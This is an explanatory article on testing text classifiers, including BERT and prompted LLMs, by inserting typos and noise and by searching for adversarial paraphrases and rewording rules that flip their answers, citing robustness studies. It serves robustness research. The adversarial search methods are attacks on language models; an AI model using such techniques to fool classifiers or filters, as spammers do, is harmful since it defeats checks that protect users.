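# Finding Text Classifiers' Errors with Typos, Noise and Adversarial Paraphrases

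## What it means to find a model's errors by changing the text

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. One way to find its mistakes is to take texts whose correct category is already known, change them in ways that should not affect the category (a typing error, a synonym, a new word order), and collect the ones it then gets wrong. Researchers have tested classifiers this way since the late 2010s. Grouping the mistakes by what they have in common can show which kinds of text the classifier handles badly.

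A text's label is its correct category, and a text together with its label is a datapoint. In a collection of film reviews, the sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" has the label "negative". In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) reordered this sentence by machine, and a classifier that had labelled the original correctly got the new version wrong.

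### Two ways to build a classifier

The older way to build a text classifier is to train a fairly small model for one task. Developers usually start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a relative such as RoBERTa or DistilBERT. These models have already learned general patterns of language from large amounts of text. The developer adds an output layer, which turns the model's numerical summary of a text into a score for each label, and then trains the whole model on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

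The newer way to classify text uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, without training it for the task. The prompt describes the task and lists the permitted labels, and the model generates one of them. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 freely downloadable models this way, mostly on requests to digital assistants and online shops. Each prompt contained a role description, the full list of labels, an instruction about the output and the user's text. A script then lowercased the generated words, stripped punctuation and articles, and accepted only an exact match with the correct label. Such a matching rule is part of the classifier and can itself cause errors. One small reasoning model scored zero on a set of voice-assistant requests because its written-out reasoning reached the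 limit of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) before any label appeared.

Fine-tuned models and prompted LLMs are both still in use, partly because of cost. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared them on short film-review excerpts. A fine-tuned BERT and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with a few solved examples, each got about 94.5% right, but a million requests cost roughly $8 with BERT and $600 with Claude. On full-length reviews, Claude led the best fine-tuned model by less than two points. Relative performance also depends on the task. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most LLMs equalled or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment, while fine-tuned models beat most LLMs on genre and topic. Newer LLMs have since replaced the ones in these comparisons, so the gaps will have changed.

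### What a good test score can hide

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, which is the share of right answers on datapoints kept out of training. The weakness of this method is that the training and test datapoints usually come from the same collection, so they share its quirks. For example, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used 90% of a standard collection of short film reviews for training and the other 10% for testing.

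Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call such quirks systematic gaps. Their example comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In both the training and test data, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can therefore improve its test score by associating these words with the other two labels, without working out how the sentences are logically related. To make such shortcuts fail, the team made small edits to test texts in ten datasets, including film reviews, usually in a way that changed the correct label. Model performance dropped, in some cases by as much as 25%.

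The argument is weaker for a prompted LLM, which nobody has fine-tuned on the training part. The objection in that case is that the test texts are too clean. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, point out that people make typing mistakes and phrase the same question in many ways, whereas a benchmark (a standard test set) usually holds one tidy version of each item. When they altered the items of several benchmarks, a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the texts used to train or test a model and the texts it receives in use.

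Accuracy also summarizes a model's results in a single number. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that this makes it hard to work out where the model is failing.

### Changing the text and keeping the label

A perturbation is a change to an input text, made to see whether the model's answer changes. Let x be the original text, y its label and f(x) the model's answer. The perturbed text is x′, and its correct label is y′. The method depends on the assumption that y′ = y. If that holds, nobody has to label the new text, and any answer to x′ other than y is a mistake.

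A flip is a change in the model's answer. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for flips in tweets that had no labels. A flip can reveal an error even without labels. If two versions of a text deserve the same label but get different answers, at least one answer must be wrong, though the test does not show which.

Readers barely notice many of these edits, but the edits change the model's input considerably. Tran (2026) explains in *perturber*, which describes an IBM tool with 68 kinds of perturbation, that an edit can preserve the meaning of a text and still produce a different token sequence. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Adv-BERT*. When "inspire" is mistyped as "inspird", BERT receives the fragments "ins", "pi" and "rd", which have little to do with inspiration.

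The assumption that an edit preserves a text's meaning can fail even when the edit is a single letter. In the film review "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", adding one letter turns "no" into "now", and a model that switches its answer to positive has made no mistake. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, rule out such changes by leaving alone very common words and all words of fewer than four letters. In longer words they edit only the inner letters, because psycholinguistic studies found that people can still read a text with those letters jumbled. Replacing words with synonyms is riskier. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged that at least 96% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve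 the meaning.

Keeping a text's meaning is stricter than keeping its label, though. Replacing "child" with "dog" in a negative film review changes what the review describes, but the review is still negative. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) separate the two for this reason in their survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, and count a perturbation as valid if the changed text still deserves its original label. Romanou and colleagues apply much the same criterion to questions. They require that the correct answer stay the same and that the text still contain what a reader needs to reach it.

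### Random changes and the worst case

After deciding which changes to permit, a tester can draw them at random, roughly as if users were mistyping, and measure the model's average accuracy. Or the tester can search for a change that makes the model misclassify the text. An adversarial paraphrase is a rewording that is meant to keep the meaning and that the tester selects because the model gets it wrong.

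Pruthi and colleagues define the worst case formally. In the notation above, with A(x) for the set of permitted versions of x:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y]\Big]$$

The term inside the minimum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single version that the model gets wrong brings a datapoint's score to 0. The outer symbol averages over datapoints. Suppose the review sentence has 200 permitted typos and exactly one of them makes the model's answer wrong. A random draw will pick that typo once in 200 tries on average, but the worst-case test counts the datapoint as a failure.

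Typos placed to cause errors can lower a model's accuracy much more than random ones. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, BERT labelled 92.9% of clean film-review sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with a typo in one randomly chosen word, 69.0% with a typo in the word that most influenced the answer, and 91.7% with a typo in the least influential word. Their published procedure tries several misspellings of a chosen word and stops at the first that changes the answer, so even the random-word result probably involved some searching.

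Jin and colleagues searched for synonym replacements that would make BERT misclassify film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they picked the words to replace at random but still searched for the most damaging substitutes, accuracy fell to 68.3%. Pruthi and colleagues lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% by altering just one character per sentence.

That last number describes what happens when somebody looks for a model's weak spot, as spammers do when they misspell words to get past a filter. It does not mean that half of all mistyped reviews will get the wrong label. A random test is a better guide to the effect of ordinary typing mistakes. Ganesh and colleagues ran one on voice-assistant requests and found that typos lowered the accuracy of the more capable LLMs by 1.3 to about 26 points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on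 average, and lowercasing did not lower it. Accuracy on clean text was a poor predictor of the loss from typos. The most accurate model lost 11.7 points, while the one that lost only 1.3 had started almost ten points lower. The test used a single random draw of typos on 500 requests, so the order of the models could well change in a repeat.

Changes to the text also make larger and newer models less accurate. Romanou and colleagues found that the most harmful word-level change on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Those benchmarks test question answering, and classification may be less affected. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), typos hurt the performance of all three model families, but less when the task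 was to choose the relation between two sentences than when it was to solve mathematical problems.

Both kinds of test can show that a model is wrong near a given text, but neither can confirm that it is right everywhere near it. Gardner and colleagues make this point about all such methods. The one-character search by Pruthi and colleagues is a partial exception, since it tries every edit that their rules permit. With two characters they don't try every edit, so the true worst case may be worse than the one they report.

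### What "error-prone" can refer to

Papers in this area use the terms error-prone, broken and adversarial datapoints, but not always for the same things. The table illustrates the difference by showing how two imaginary models label four versions of the film-review sentence. The correct label for all four is negative. Only the failure on the reordered version is based on a recorded case, from Iyyer and colleagues, whose classifier was of a type older than BERT.

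| Version | Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer | none | negative (right) | positive (wrong) |
| there is no plaesure in watching a child suffer | typo | positive (wrong) | negative (right) |
| there is no enjoyment in watching a child suffer | synonym | negative (right) | positive (wrong) |
| in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure | reordering | positive (wrong) | positive (wrong) |

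Model B misclassifies the original text, so checking its label is enough to find the error, without any perturbation. Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, use "error-prone" mainly in this sense, and test their method by counting how many of the selected datapoints the model misclassifies.

Model A classifies the original correctly, but the typo and the reordering each flip its answer, while the synonym does not. Iyyer and colleagues call a correctly classified original "broken" if the model gets at least one of its paraphrases wrong. By that definition, 41.8% of their film-review sentences were broken. This percentage counts originals, so it doesn't measure how many of the paraphrases failed.

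The perturbed text is also a datapoint, with a label carried over from the original. Model A misclassifies "There is no plaesure in watching a child suffer", for example. One fragile original can yield dozens of such texts, so counting them gives a very different total from counting originals.

The typo turned Model B's wrong answer into a right one, perhaps by hiding the word "pleasure", which had misled the model. Such accidental corrections are common enough to distort results. Tran reports a test on school science questions in which swapping easily confused words left each model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, although around fifty of its answers changed. Comparing only the accuracy before and after the swap would miss these changes.

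### Error slices

A list of individual mistakes is hard to act on, so testers next look for what the mistakes have in common. Hua and colleagues define a slice as a set of datapoints with a common attribute, and an error slice as one on which the model's accuracy is low, in practice below a threshold that the tester sets. For example, film reviews in which "no" comes before a pleasant word are a slice. If a model does well on reviews in general but badly on these, they are an error slice for that model, though perhaps not for another.

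Working by hand, Ribeiro and colleagues found a large difference between two models that test accuracy did not reveal. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews, had test accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. On sentences built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

The choice of texts to group affects what the tester learns. Grouping the perturbed texts may show little more than that the misspellings the tester added cause errors, while grouping the original texts that the model gets wrong once they are misspelled can show which sentences are vulnerable to misspelling.

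Slice discovery algorithms look for error slices without knowing in advance which attributes matter. Hua and colleagues, who built the DEIM benchmark to compare such algorithms, name tests with noise and tests with adversarial text as earlier ways of finding where models err. Their adversarial examples include the paraphrases of Iyyer and colleagues and the 2018 Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules, which are rewording rules that flip a model's answer on many texts. In those tests, the researcher chooses a kind of change and measures how much it harms the model's performance, whereas slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes and looks for a description of the texts where they occur.

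## Making typos and other noise

To test how typos affect a classifier, a tester has to choose which errors to insert, how many, and in which words. The errors can be synthetic noise, which a program generates by rule or at random, or natural noise, which people produced while writing. Two tests described as using "10% typos" can differ in all these choices.

Sperduti and Moreo's (2026) survey, *Misspellings in natural language processing*, lists seven operations that researchers use to generate misspellings. A program can add a letter to a word ("misspell" becomes "missprell"), delete one ("mispell"), substitute one ("mrsspell"), swap two neighbours ("mispsell"), imitate hitting a nearby key by mistake, shuffle the inner letters, or shuffle all of them. Most published work uses synthetic noise because it is easy to produce and works on any dataset. Real misspellings are fairly rare in most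 text, so collecting them requires searching through a lot of it.

### An experiment on machine translation

The experiment that drew the most attention to the problem tested translation systems rather than classifiers. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) inserted errors into transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, then measured how well several systems translated the results into English. They created artificial errors in four ways.

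| Operation | What the program does | "noise" becomes | Words it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring inner letters | nosie | all with four letters or more |
| Middle random | shuffles all letters except the first and last | nisoe | all with four letters or more |
| Fully random | shuffles all letters | iones | all |
| Keyboard typo | replaces one letter with that of an adjacent key | noide | all |

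The natural noise came from a lookup table that listed, for each correctly spelt word, misspellings that people had made. The French entries came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers, and the German ones from both kinds of source. A program replaced each word that had entries in the table with one of its misspellings, chosen at random with equal probability, and left other words unchanged. The German table covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, but those words made up 40% of the German test text.

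Sperduti and Moreo call this hybrid noise because the errors are real but a program places them in the text. The noise is not fully realistic, because the program is no more likely to choose a common misspelling than one that a single learner made once, and it misspells every occurrence of a listed word.

Belinkov and Bisk scored the translations with BLEU, a standard automatic measure that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It compares a system's output with a human translation of the same text. Let p₁ be the share of the output's words that also occur in the human version, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. Then

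$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version, in which case it is smaller. An output identical to the human version scores 100. On clean text, the systems in this experiment scored between about 26 and 43.

Nematus, a translation system that splits words into fragments much as BERT does, scored 34.22 on clean German. Its score fell to 10.68 with natural noise, 3.39 with swaps, 0.61 with keyboard typos, and 0.29 with fully shuffled words. The two other systems that translated German also lost more than half their score under every kind of noise.

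Real misspellings altered less of the text than swaps did, so these results don't show that swaps are three times as harmful. The misspellings replaced about 40% of the words in the French and German test texts and 51% in the Czech, whereas the swaps altered every word of four letters or more and the keyboard typos altered every word. A fair comparison would require altering the same words with each kind of error.

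The scores are also a poor guide to how far a classifier's accuracy would fall, because a classifier may need only a few informative words, while a translation system has to render every word. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which errors in up to 40% of the words hurt two older topic classifiers less than expected. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that many of the damaged words had carried little information. Fine-tuned language models have not always done so well. According to the survey, Moradi and Samwald (2021) found that synthetic misspellings lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 33% in text classification and 30% in sentiment analysis.

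### Whether invented errors can stand in for real ones

Belinkov and Bisk also trained systems on noisy text. Training on shuffled letters and keyboard typos hardly helped with human misspellings, which suggests that these synthetic errors don't closely resemble human ones. A German system trained on clean text scored 14.02 on natural noise. The same kind of system trained on a mixture of fully shuffled words and keyboard typos scored above 31 on each of those, but only 15.59 on natural noise.

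Training on natural errors raised the score on natural noise to 34.59 but lowered the score on clean text from 34.79 to 25.79. The 34.59 overstates how well the model handles new misspellings, because the training and test errors came from the same table and many of the exact misspellings in the test had already occurred in training.

To see how the human errors differed from the synthetic ones, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. Of these, 34% were phonetic spellings, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% left out a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb endings, swapped letters and inserted letters. None of the four synthetic operations drops a letter or produces phonetic spellings, so about two-thirds of the sample consisted of kinds of error the systems had not trained on. The mismatch is large, although 40 examples are too few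 for precise percentages and some of the errors came from language learners.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) replied that synthetic noise does help if it includes deletions and insertions. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and made one edit to each of the others, split equally among deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. On German text with natural errors in 39% of the words, this training raised the translation score from 12.49 to 23.34. On clean German, it lowered the score by less than one point.

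Karpukhin and colleagues then left out one operation at a time. The score was 14.96 without deletions, 18.81 without insertions, 20.23 without substitutions and 23.07 without swaps. Deletions therefore mattered most, which fits the large share of omissions in the German sample, and swaps hardly mattered. The missing operations may not explain the whole disagreement, since Karpukhin and colleagues also used a newer type of system, lighter noise, and fresh errors on every pass through the training data. Even their improved system scored about ten points lower than it did on clean text. Still, a tester who uses only swaps and keyboard slips will miss a large share of the errors that people make.

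The same training made almost no difference on Reddit posts. Scores went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Those posts are unusual for their slang, new names, emoticons and clipped words such as "catho" for "catholique". Changing one letter produces none of these, and misspellings are not especially common in the posts. A classifier that passes a typo test may therefore still do badly on informal text.

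### How many errors to insert

A noise rate of 10% can mean that there is one typo for every ten words, or that the program alters 10% of the words. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which adds noise to texts that LLMs judge, the rate is the chance that the program attempts a change at each word, for typos, or at each punctuation mark, for missing punctuation. The same rate therefore does much less damage when the program removes punctuation than when it adds typos.

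Making typos from a lookup table may change far fewer words than the tester intended. When Karpukhin and colleagues gave each German word a 25% chance of an error, only 9.7% of the words changed, because most had no entry in the table. The score of their system trained on clean text fell from 34.20 to 27.93. It was 32.73 when 2.4% of the words changed. Readers can compare such results across experiments only if the tester reports the share of words that actually changed.

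To choose a realistic error rate, a tester needs to know how often people make mistakes. Sperduti and Moreo found no generally agreed figures, since the rate depends on the kind of text and on what counts as a misspelling. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021), Náplava, Popel and colleagues compared collections of writing that annotators had corrected. Errors affected 4.7% of the words in essays by native English-speaking students and 6.6% to 11.7% in three collections by learners of English. In Czech, the rate was 5.8% for native students, 15.6% for web discussions and 22.1% for essays by learners. These counts include grammar and punctuation errors, so the rates for typing mistakes alone are lower.

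At the other extreme, *When Noise Fabricates Bias* cites a 2014 study in which about a quarter of the words in text messages had nonstandard spellings, which would include deliberate ones such as "u" for "you".

Errors are also spread unevenly across texts. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, found spelling errors in only 9% of the questions that users wrote freely. A test that puts a typo into every message measures accuracy on mistyped messages, but most messages contain no typos. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of clean messages right and 80% of mistyped ones. If 9% of messages contain a typo and are otherwise like the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.91 × 90% + 0.09 × 80%, or 89.1%.

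### Generators fitted to human errors

Náplava and colleagues used their corrected texts to build a noise generator, KaziText, that takes the kinds of error and their frequencies from real writing. Earlier toolkits such as WildNLP left the amount of noise to the researcher's judgement. KaziText distinguishes eight kinds of error: missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong prefixes or suffixes, punctuation, spacing, word order, and common slips such as writing "a" for "the". It estimates how likely each kind is for each group of writers, such as native students or second-language learners. It draws a separate error rate for each sentence, because some sentences contain many more mistakes than others, and then adds errors of the eight kinds using the group's probabilities. The tester can scale the overall amount of noise up or down.

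With this generator, the performance of several language-processing systems fell roughly in a straight line as the share of altered words rose to 30%. It fell similarly with the mixtures of errors made by different groups of people, so Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the type. But they tested mixtures that real groups produce, and a single operation could have a different effect. The type also matters more for some tasks. Putting a whole text in lower case lowered the score of a system that finds names by more than 30 points in English and Czech, where capitals help to identify names.

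The KaziText paper also uses natural noise: 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into a translation website, each with a corrected version. A translation system scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. Training on KaziText's errors raised the score on the originals to 47.0, so the generated errors were realistic enough to recover about half of the loss. Comparing texts as people typed them with corrected versions is the most direct way to measure the effect of natural noise, but it requires someone to write the corrections.

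MulTypo, the generator that *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduced, imitates typing on a physical keyboard in twelve languages. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the number of words in the text by the chosen rate and round to the nearest whole number. This is the number of typos to insert.
2. Draw a word. Longer words attract more typos, so a word's chance is proportional to the square root of its length. The program skips one-letter words, digits and number words.
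3. Draw an operation. Deletion, replacement and transposition (a swap of neighbouring letters) each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%.
4. Draw a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between.
5. Make the edit. A replacement or insertion uses the key directly to the left or right, and a transposition exchanges only letters that a touch typist types with different hands. If the edit is impossible or changes nothing, try another operation.
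6. Halve the word's weight, so that the next typo will more probably fall elsewhere, and repeat until the text has enough typos.

MulTypo's developers asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in sentences looked natural. Half of the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that uses the same four operations but ignores keyboard layout. On average, English readers judged the typos natural in 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of 15 naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

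They then tested 18 freely downloadable models of up to 13 billion parameters at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. On XNLI, a sentence-pair classification task, the Qwen models' accuracy barely changed at 10%, and the OLMo models lost less than ten points even at 70%. On school mathematics, Qwen's accuracy fell from around 40% to around 27% at the highest rate. Including solved examples in the prompt generally raised the multilingual models' scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and mistyped text.

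Larger models were more robust in some model families. At a 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. All of these models are small by current standards. Sperduti and Moreo conclude from the wider literature that commercial LLMs tend to handle misspellings better than open ones, possibly because their training data includes so much untidy web text.

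Whether realistic typos are worth the extra effort seems to depend on the task. With one Qwen model, naive typos lowered scores significantly more than MulTypo's realistic ones on mathematics and reading comprehension, but on XNLI the difference was small and could easily have been chance. A second comparison, with a Gemma model, added WikiTypos, a collection of edits from Wikipedia's history. At a typo rate of 70%, the model scored 38.8 on mathematics with MulTypo, 16.4 with WikiTypos and 12.0 with naive typos. Its XNLI scores were much closer together, at 43.2, 38.8 and 40.7 respectively.

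In the paper's results, MulTypo has the mildest effect of the three on all five tasks at 70% and on four of the five at 40%, although the paper describes its effect as generally between those of the other two. MulTypo's typos may be milder than real ones, or WikiTypos may be too harsh, since it includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning.

*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) later used MulTypo to test fine-tuned classifiers also, on film reviews and sentence pairs. It measured how much the typos lengthened the input and how much they lowered accuracy. Typos lengthen the input because a mistyped word often splits into more tokens, as "inspird" does in BERT. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, models whose vocabulary consists largely of whole words tended to be more vulnerable to typos than models that use smaller pieces.

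Other generators imitate particular kinds of user. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) combines spelling errors with clumsy phrasing to represent language learners, and with an informal tone to represent lazy users. For spelling errors, it generates 20 versions of a prompt at each setting, so the result depends less on any one random draw.

### Errors that depend on how people type

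MulTypo does not cover touchscreens, where fingers miss keys in other ways and automatic correction interferes. *KeySense* (2026), a study of ten-finger typing on touchscreens with the hands resting on the glass, describes a generator that imitates these misses. For each letter, the generator fits a statistical distribution to the places where people's fingertips landed around the key. A simulated tap that lands nearer to another key becomes a substitution, and one that falls between keys becomes a deletion. The generator also simulates accidental touches by resting fingers, which can add several letters at once.

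In some languages, the keys a writer presses differ from the characters that appear on the screen. Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and a program called an input method editor converts it into Japanese characters, so one misplaced key can change the whole word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka", which becomes 参加 (participation), while "sanak" becomes the meaningless 三亜k.

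They tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions, with five kinds of error. The first two imitate slips made before the typed Roman letters are converted to Japanese: swapped letters, as in "sanak" for "sanka", and wrong letters, as in "nosetu" for "noseru". The third is a wrong choice among words that sound alike, such as 酸化 (oxidation) for 参加 (participation). The fourth imitates typing an English word with the Japanese converter still on, so that part of the word turns into Japanese characters. The fifth replaces ordinary Roman letters and digits with the wide versions found in Japanese fonts. The program altered 10% of the characters or words to which an error could apply, with at least one change per question, and left the answer options unchanged.

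| Kind of error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 60.9% |
| exchanged letters before conversion | 56.2% |
| wrong letter before conversion | 54.2% |
| wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed with the converter on | 60.9% |
| wide letters and digits | 61.0% |

Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question often gave the models enough information to make up for a wrong word. But the harmless errors may also have been rarer. The last two kinds need Roman letters or digits, and the same-sound errors came from a fixed list of words, so there may have been nothing to change in many questions, despite the intended minimum. On one of the three question sets, which tests everyday knowledge, four of the eleven models had exactly the same accuracy under all three of these conditions as on the clean questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

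Each written syllable in Korean is a block of several letters, which the writer types one by one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a realistic Korean typo happens inside the block. It may turn the syllable into a different valid one or leave a stray letter next to it. A generator that exchanges whole syllables produces neither kind of error. The accuracy of all four models in the study fell steadily as the number of realistic typos rose.

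### One sentence at two rates

The film-review sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" has nine words. At a rate of 10%, MulTypo's rules give 0.9 typos, which rounds to one. At 40%, they give 3.6, which rounds to four. The table shows one possible outcome for each rate and the result of Belinkov and Bisk's swaps.

| Procedure | Result | Words altered |
|---|---|---|
| MulTypo's rules at 10% | there is no plesure in watching a child suffer | 1 of 9 |
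| MulTypo's rules at 40% | therte is no plesure in watcjing a chidl suffer | 4 of 9 |
| one swap in every word of four letters or more | tehre is no plaesure in wathcing a chlid sufefr | 5 of 9 |

The program makes the first typo, "plesure", in three draws. "Pleasure" has eight letters, so its weight is √8, or 2.83. The weights of all the words that the program may alter add up to 16.82, so it picks this word with a probability of about 17%. It then picks deletion with a probability of 28% and the fourth letter with a probability of 13%, which makes the probability of all three draws about 0.6%. In the second row, the "t" in "therte" is next to "r" on the keyboard, the "j" in "watcjing" is next to "h", and a touch typist types the "l" and "d" of "chidl" with different hands.

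The word "no" has a weight of 1.41 and gets the first typo in about one of twelve draws. With four typos, the chance that at least one hits it is about one in three. MulTypo can delete the "o" and leave "there is n pleasure in watching a child suffer". Some readers would still guess the meaning, but others might take the "n" for a stray keystroke and read the sentence as praise. MulTypo cannot produce "now", because "w" is not next to "o" on the keyboard. The swaps never change "no", since it has only two letters.

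Before running a model on noisy texts, a tester should read a sample of them and look for these faults:

- Typos in the answer options or the list of labels. MulTypo's developers damaged the options of their multiple-choice questions along with the questions, while Mibayashi and Ohshima left theirs clean. If a prompt contains a misspelt label, an LLM may copy the misspelling, and a script that accepts only exact matches will count the answer as wrong.
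- Destroyed negations. Leaving short words alone, as Pruthi and colleagues do, protects "no" and "not" but not "never" or "without".
- Words that nobody can read. "Iones" for "noise" is one example. In the Japanese study, one wrong key turned 単語 (word) into the meaningless 派n後. If people cannot recover the word either, a wrong answer is no evidence of a weakness in the model.
- Texts that the program has not changed. At a rate of 10%, MulTypo's rounding gives a four-word request no typos at all, so a set of short requests can pass through almost untouched.
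- Results from a single random draw. Náplava and colleagues repeated every experiment with five different draws and reported how much the results varied.

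## Searching for paraphrases that change the model's answer

Inserting a typo doesn't require any analysis of what a sentence means, but a useful paraphrase has to keep the meaning while changing the words. Searching for adversarial paraphrases therefore involves writing candidates that probably mean the same as the original and running the classifier on them until its answer changes. Most methods treat the classifier as a black box, using its answers and sometimes the score it gives each label, but not its internal workings.

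### Three ways to write candidates

Until large language models became good at rewriting, researchers mostly produced candidate paraphrases in one of three ways. Back-translation machine-translates a sentence into another language and back. Controlled rewriting gives a model the sentence and a grammatical structure that the new version should have. Word substitution keeps the structure and replaces individual words with synonyms.

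| Method | "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | there is no joy in seeing a child suffer | fluent, and needs no rules or synonym lists | keeps close to the original structure |
| Controlled rewriting | in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure | tests large changes in word order | can lose words or produce nonsense |
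| Word substitution | there is no pleasure in watching a kid suffer | works on long texts and shows which words matter | a synonym may not fit the context |

The program that Iyyer and colleagues built produced the reordered sentence, and the other two examples are invented. Back-translation often leaves a sentence's structure unchanged. When the same team compared the top levels of the sentences' grammar trees, 28.7% of back-translations matched the original. Translation errors also accumulate in long texts, which limits back-translation to single sentences.

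### Equivalent sentences with different answers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used back-translation to look for what they call semantically equivalent adversaries, or SEAs. With x for the original text, x′ for the paraphrase and f for the model, the definition is

$$\text{SEA}(x,x') = \mathbf{1}\big[\,x \text{ and } x' \text{ are equivalent, and } f(x) \neq f(x')\,\big]$$

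This equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The definition does not depend on the correct label, so an SEA could also be a paraphrase that changes a wrong answer to a right one. In their experiments, the three researchers started only from texts that the model had classified correctly, so every SEA exposed an error.

To decide whether two sentences are equivalent, they used the translation systems themselves. Let P(x′|x) be the probability that translating x into French or Portuguese and back produces x′. This takes account of both meaning and fluency, because translation systems learn what normal sentences look like. But the raw probability is not comparable between sentences. If a sentence has twenty good paraphrases, they share the probability among them, and each looks worse than the only good paraphrase of some other sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided by the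 probability of getting the original sentence back:

$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

A paraphrase passes if S is at least 0.0008. This threshold was chosen because it best separated the equivalent paraphrases from the rest in a sample judged by crowd workers. A paraphrase can therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. The threshold is stricter than it looks, because a sentence's probability is a product of word probabilities and one unusual word can lower it enormously.

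The search runs the model on the candidates in order of S and stops when the answer changes or S falls below the threshold. In one example, a model for answering questions about pictures correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?" A lower-ranked candidate, "How color is tray?", also changed the answer but is ungrammatical.

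Ribeiro and colleagues compared the search program with people. They showed each of 100 correctly classified film-review sentences to three crowd workers, who had ten attempts to reword it so that the classifier got it wrong. Other workers then judged whether the new wording kept the meaning. People succeeded in 25% of cases and the program's top candidate in 26%. The rate rose to 33% when workers picked the best of the program's top five candidates, because the program's score often ranked a bad paraphrase first and a good one slightly lower.

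People and the program also found different failures. The program's successful rewordings differed from the original by an average of 9 characters, and the human ones by 43. The program, for example, changed "They are" to "They're". A person changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point", which the translation systems were unlikely to produce.

### From single cases to rules

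A long list of SEAs is tedious to read, and many of them involve the same change. Ribeiro and colleagues turned them into search-and-replace rules, called semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), in five steps:

1. Find the words that changed. Going from "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" suggests the rule "What → Which".
2. Propose wider versions that include neighbouring words or their parts of speech, such as "What color → Which color" and "What + noun → Which + noun".
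3. Apply each rule to many texts and discard it if fewer than 90% of the results pass the equivalence test. "What → Which" fails because it also produces "Which is he doing?"
4. Choose a small set of rules that together flip as many texts as possible.
5. Ask a person to accept or reject each rule.

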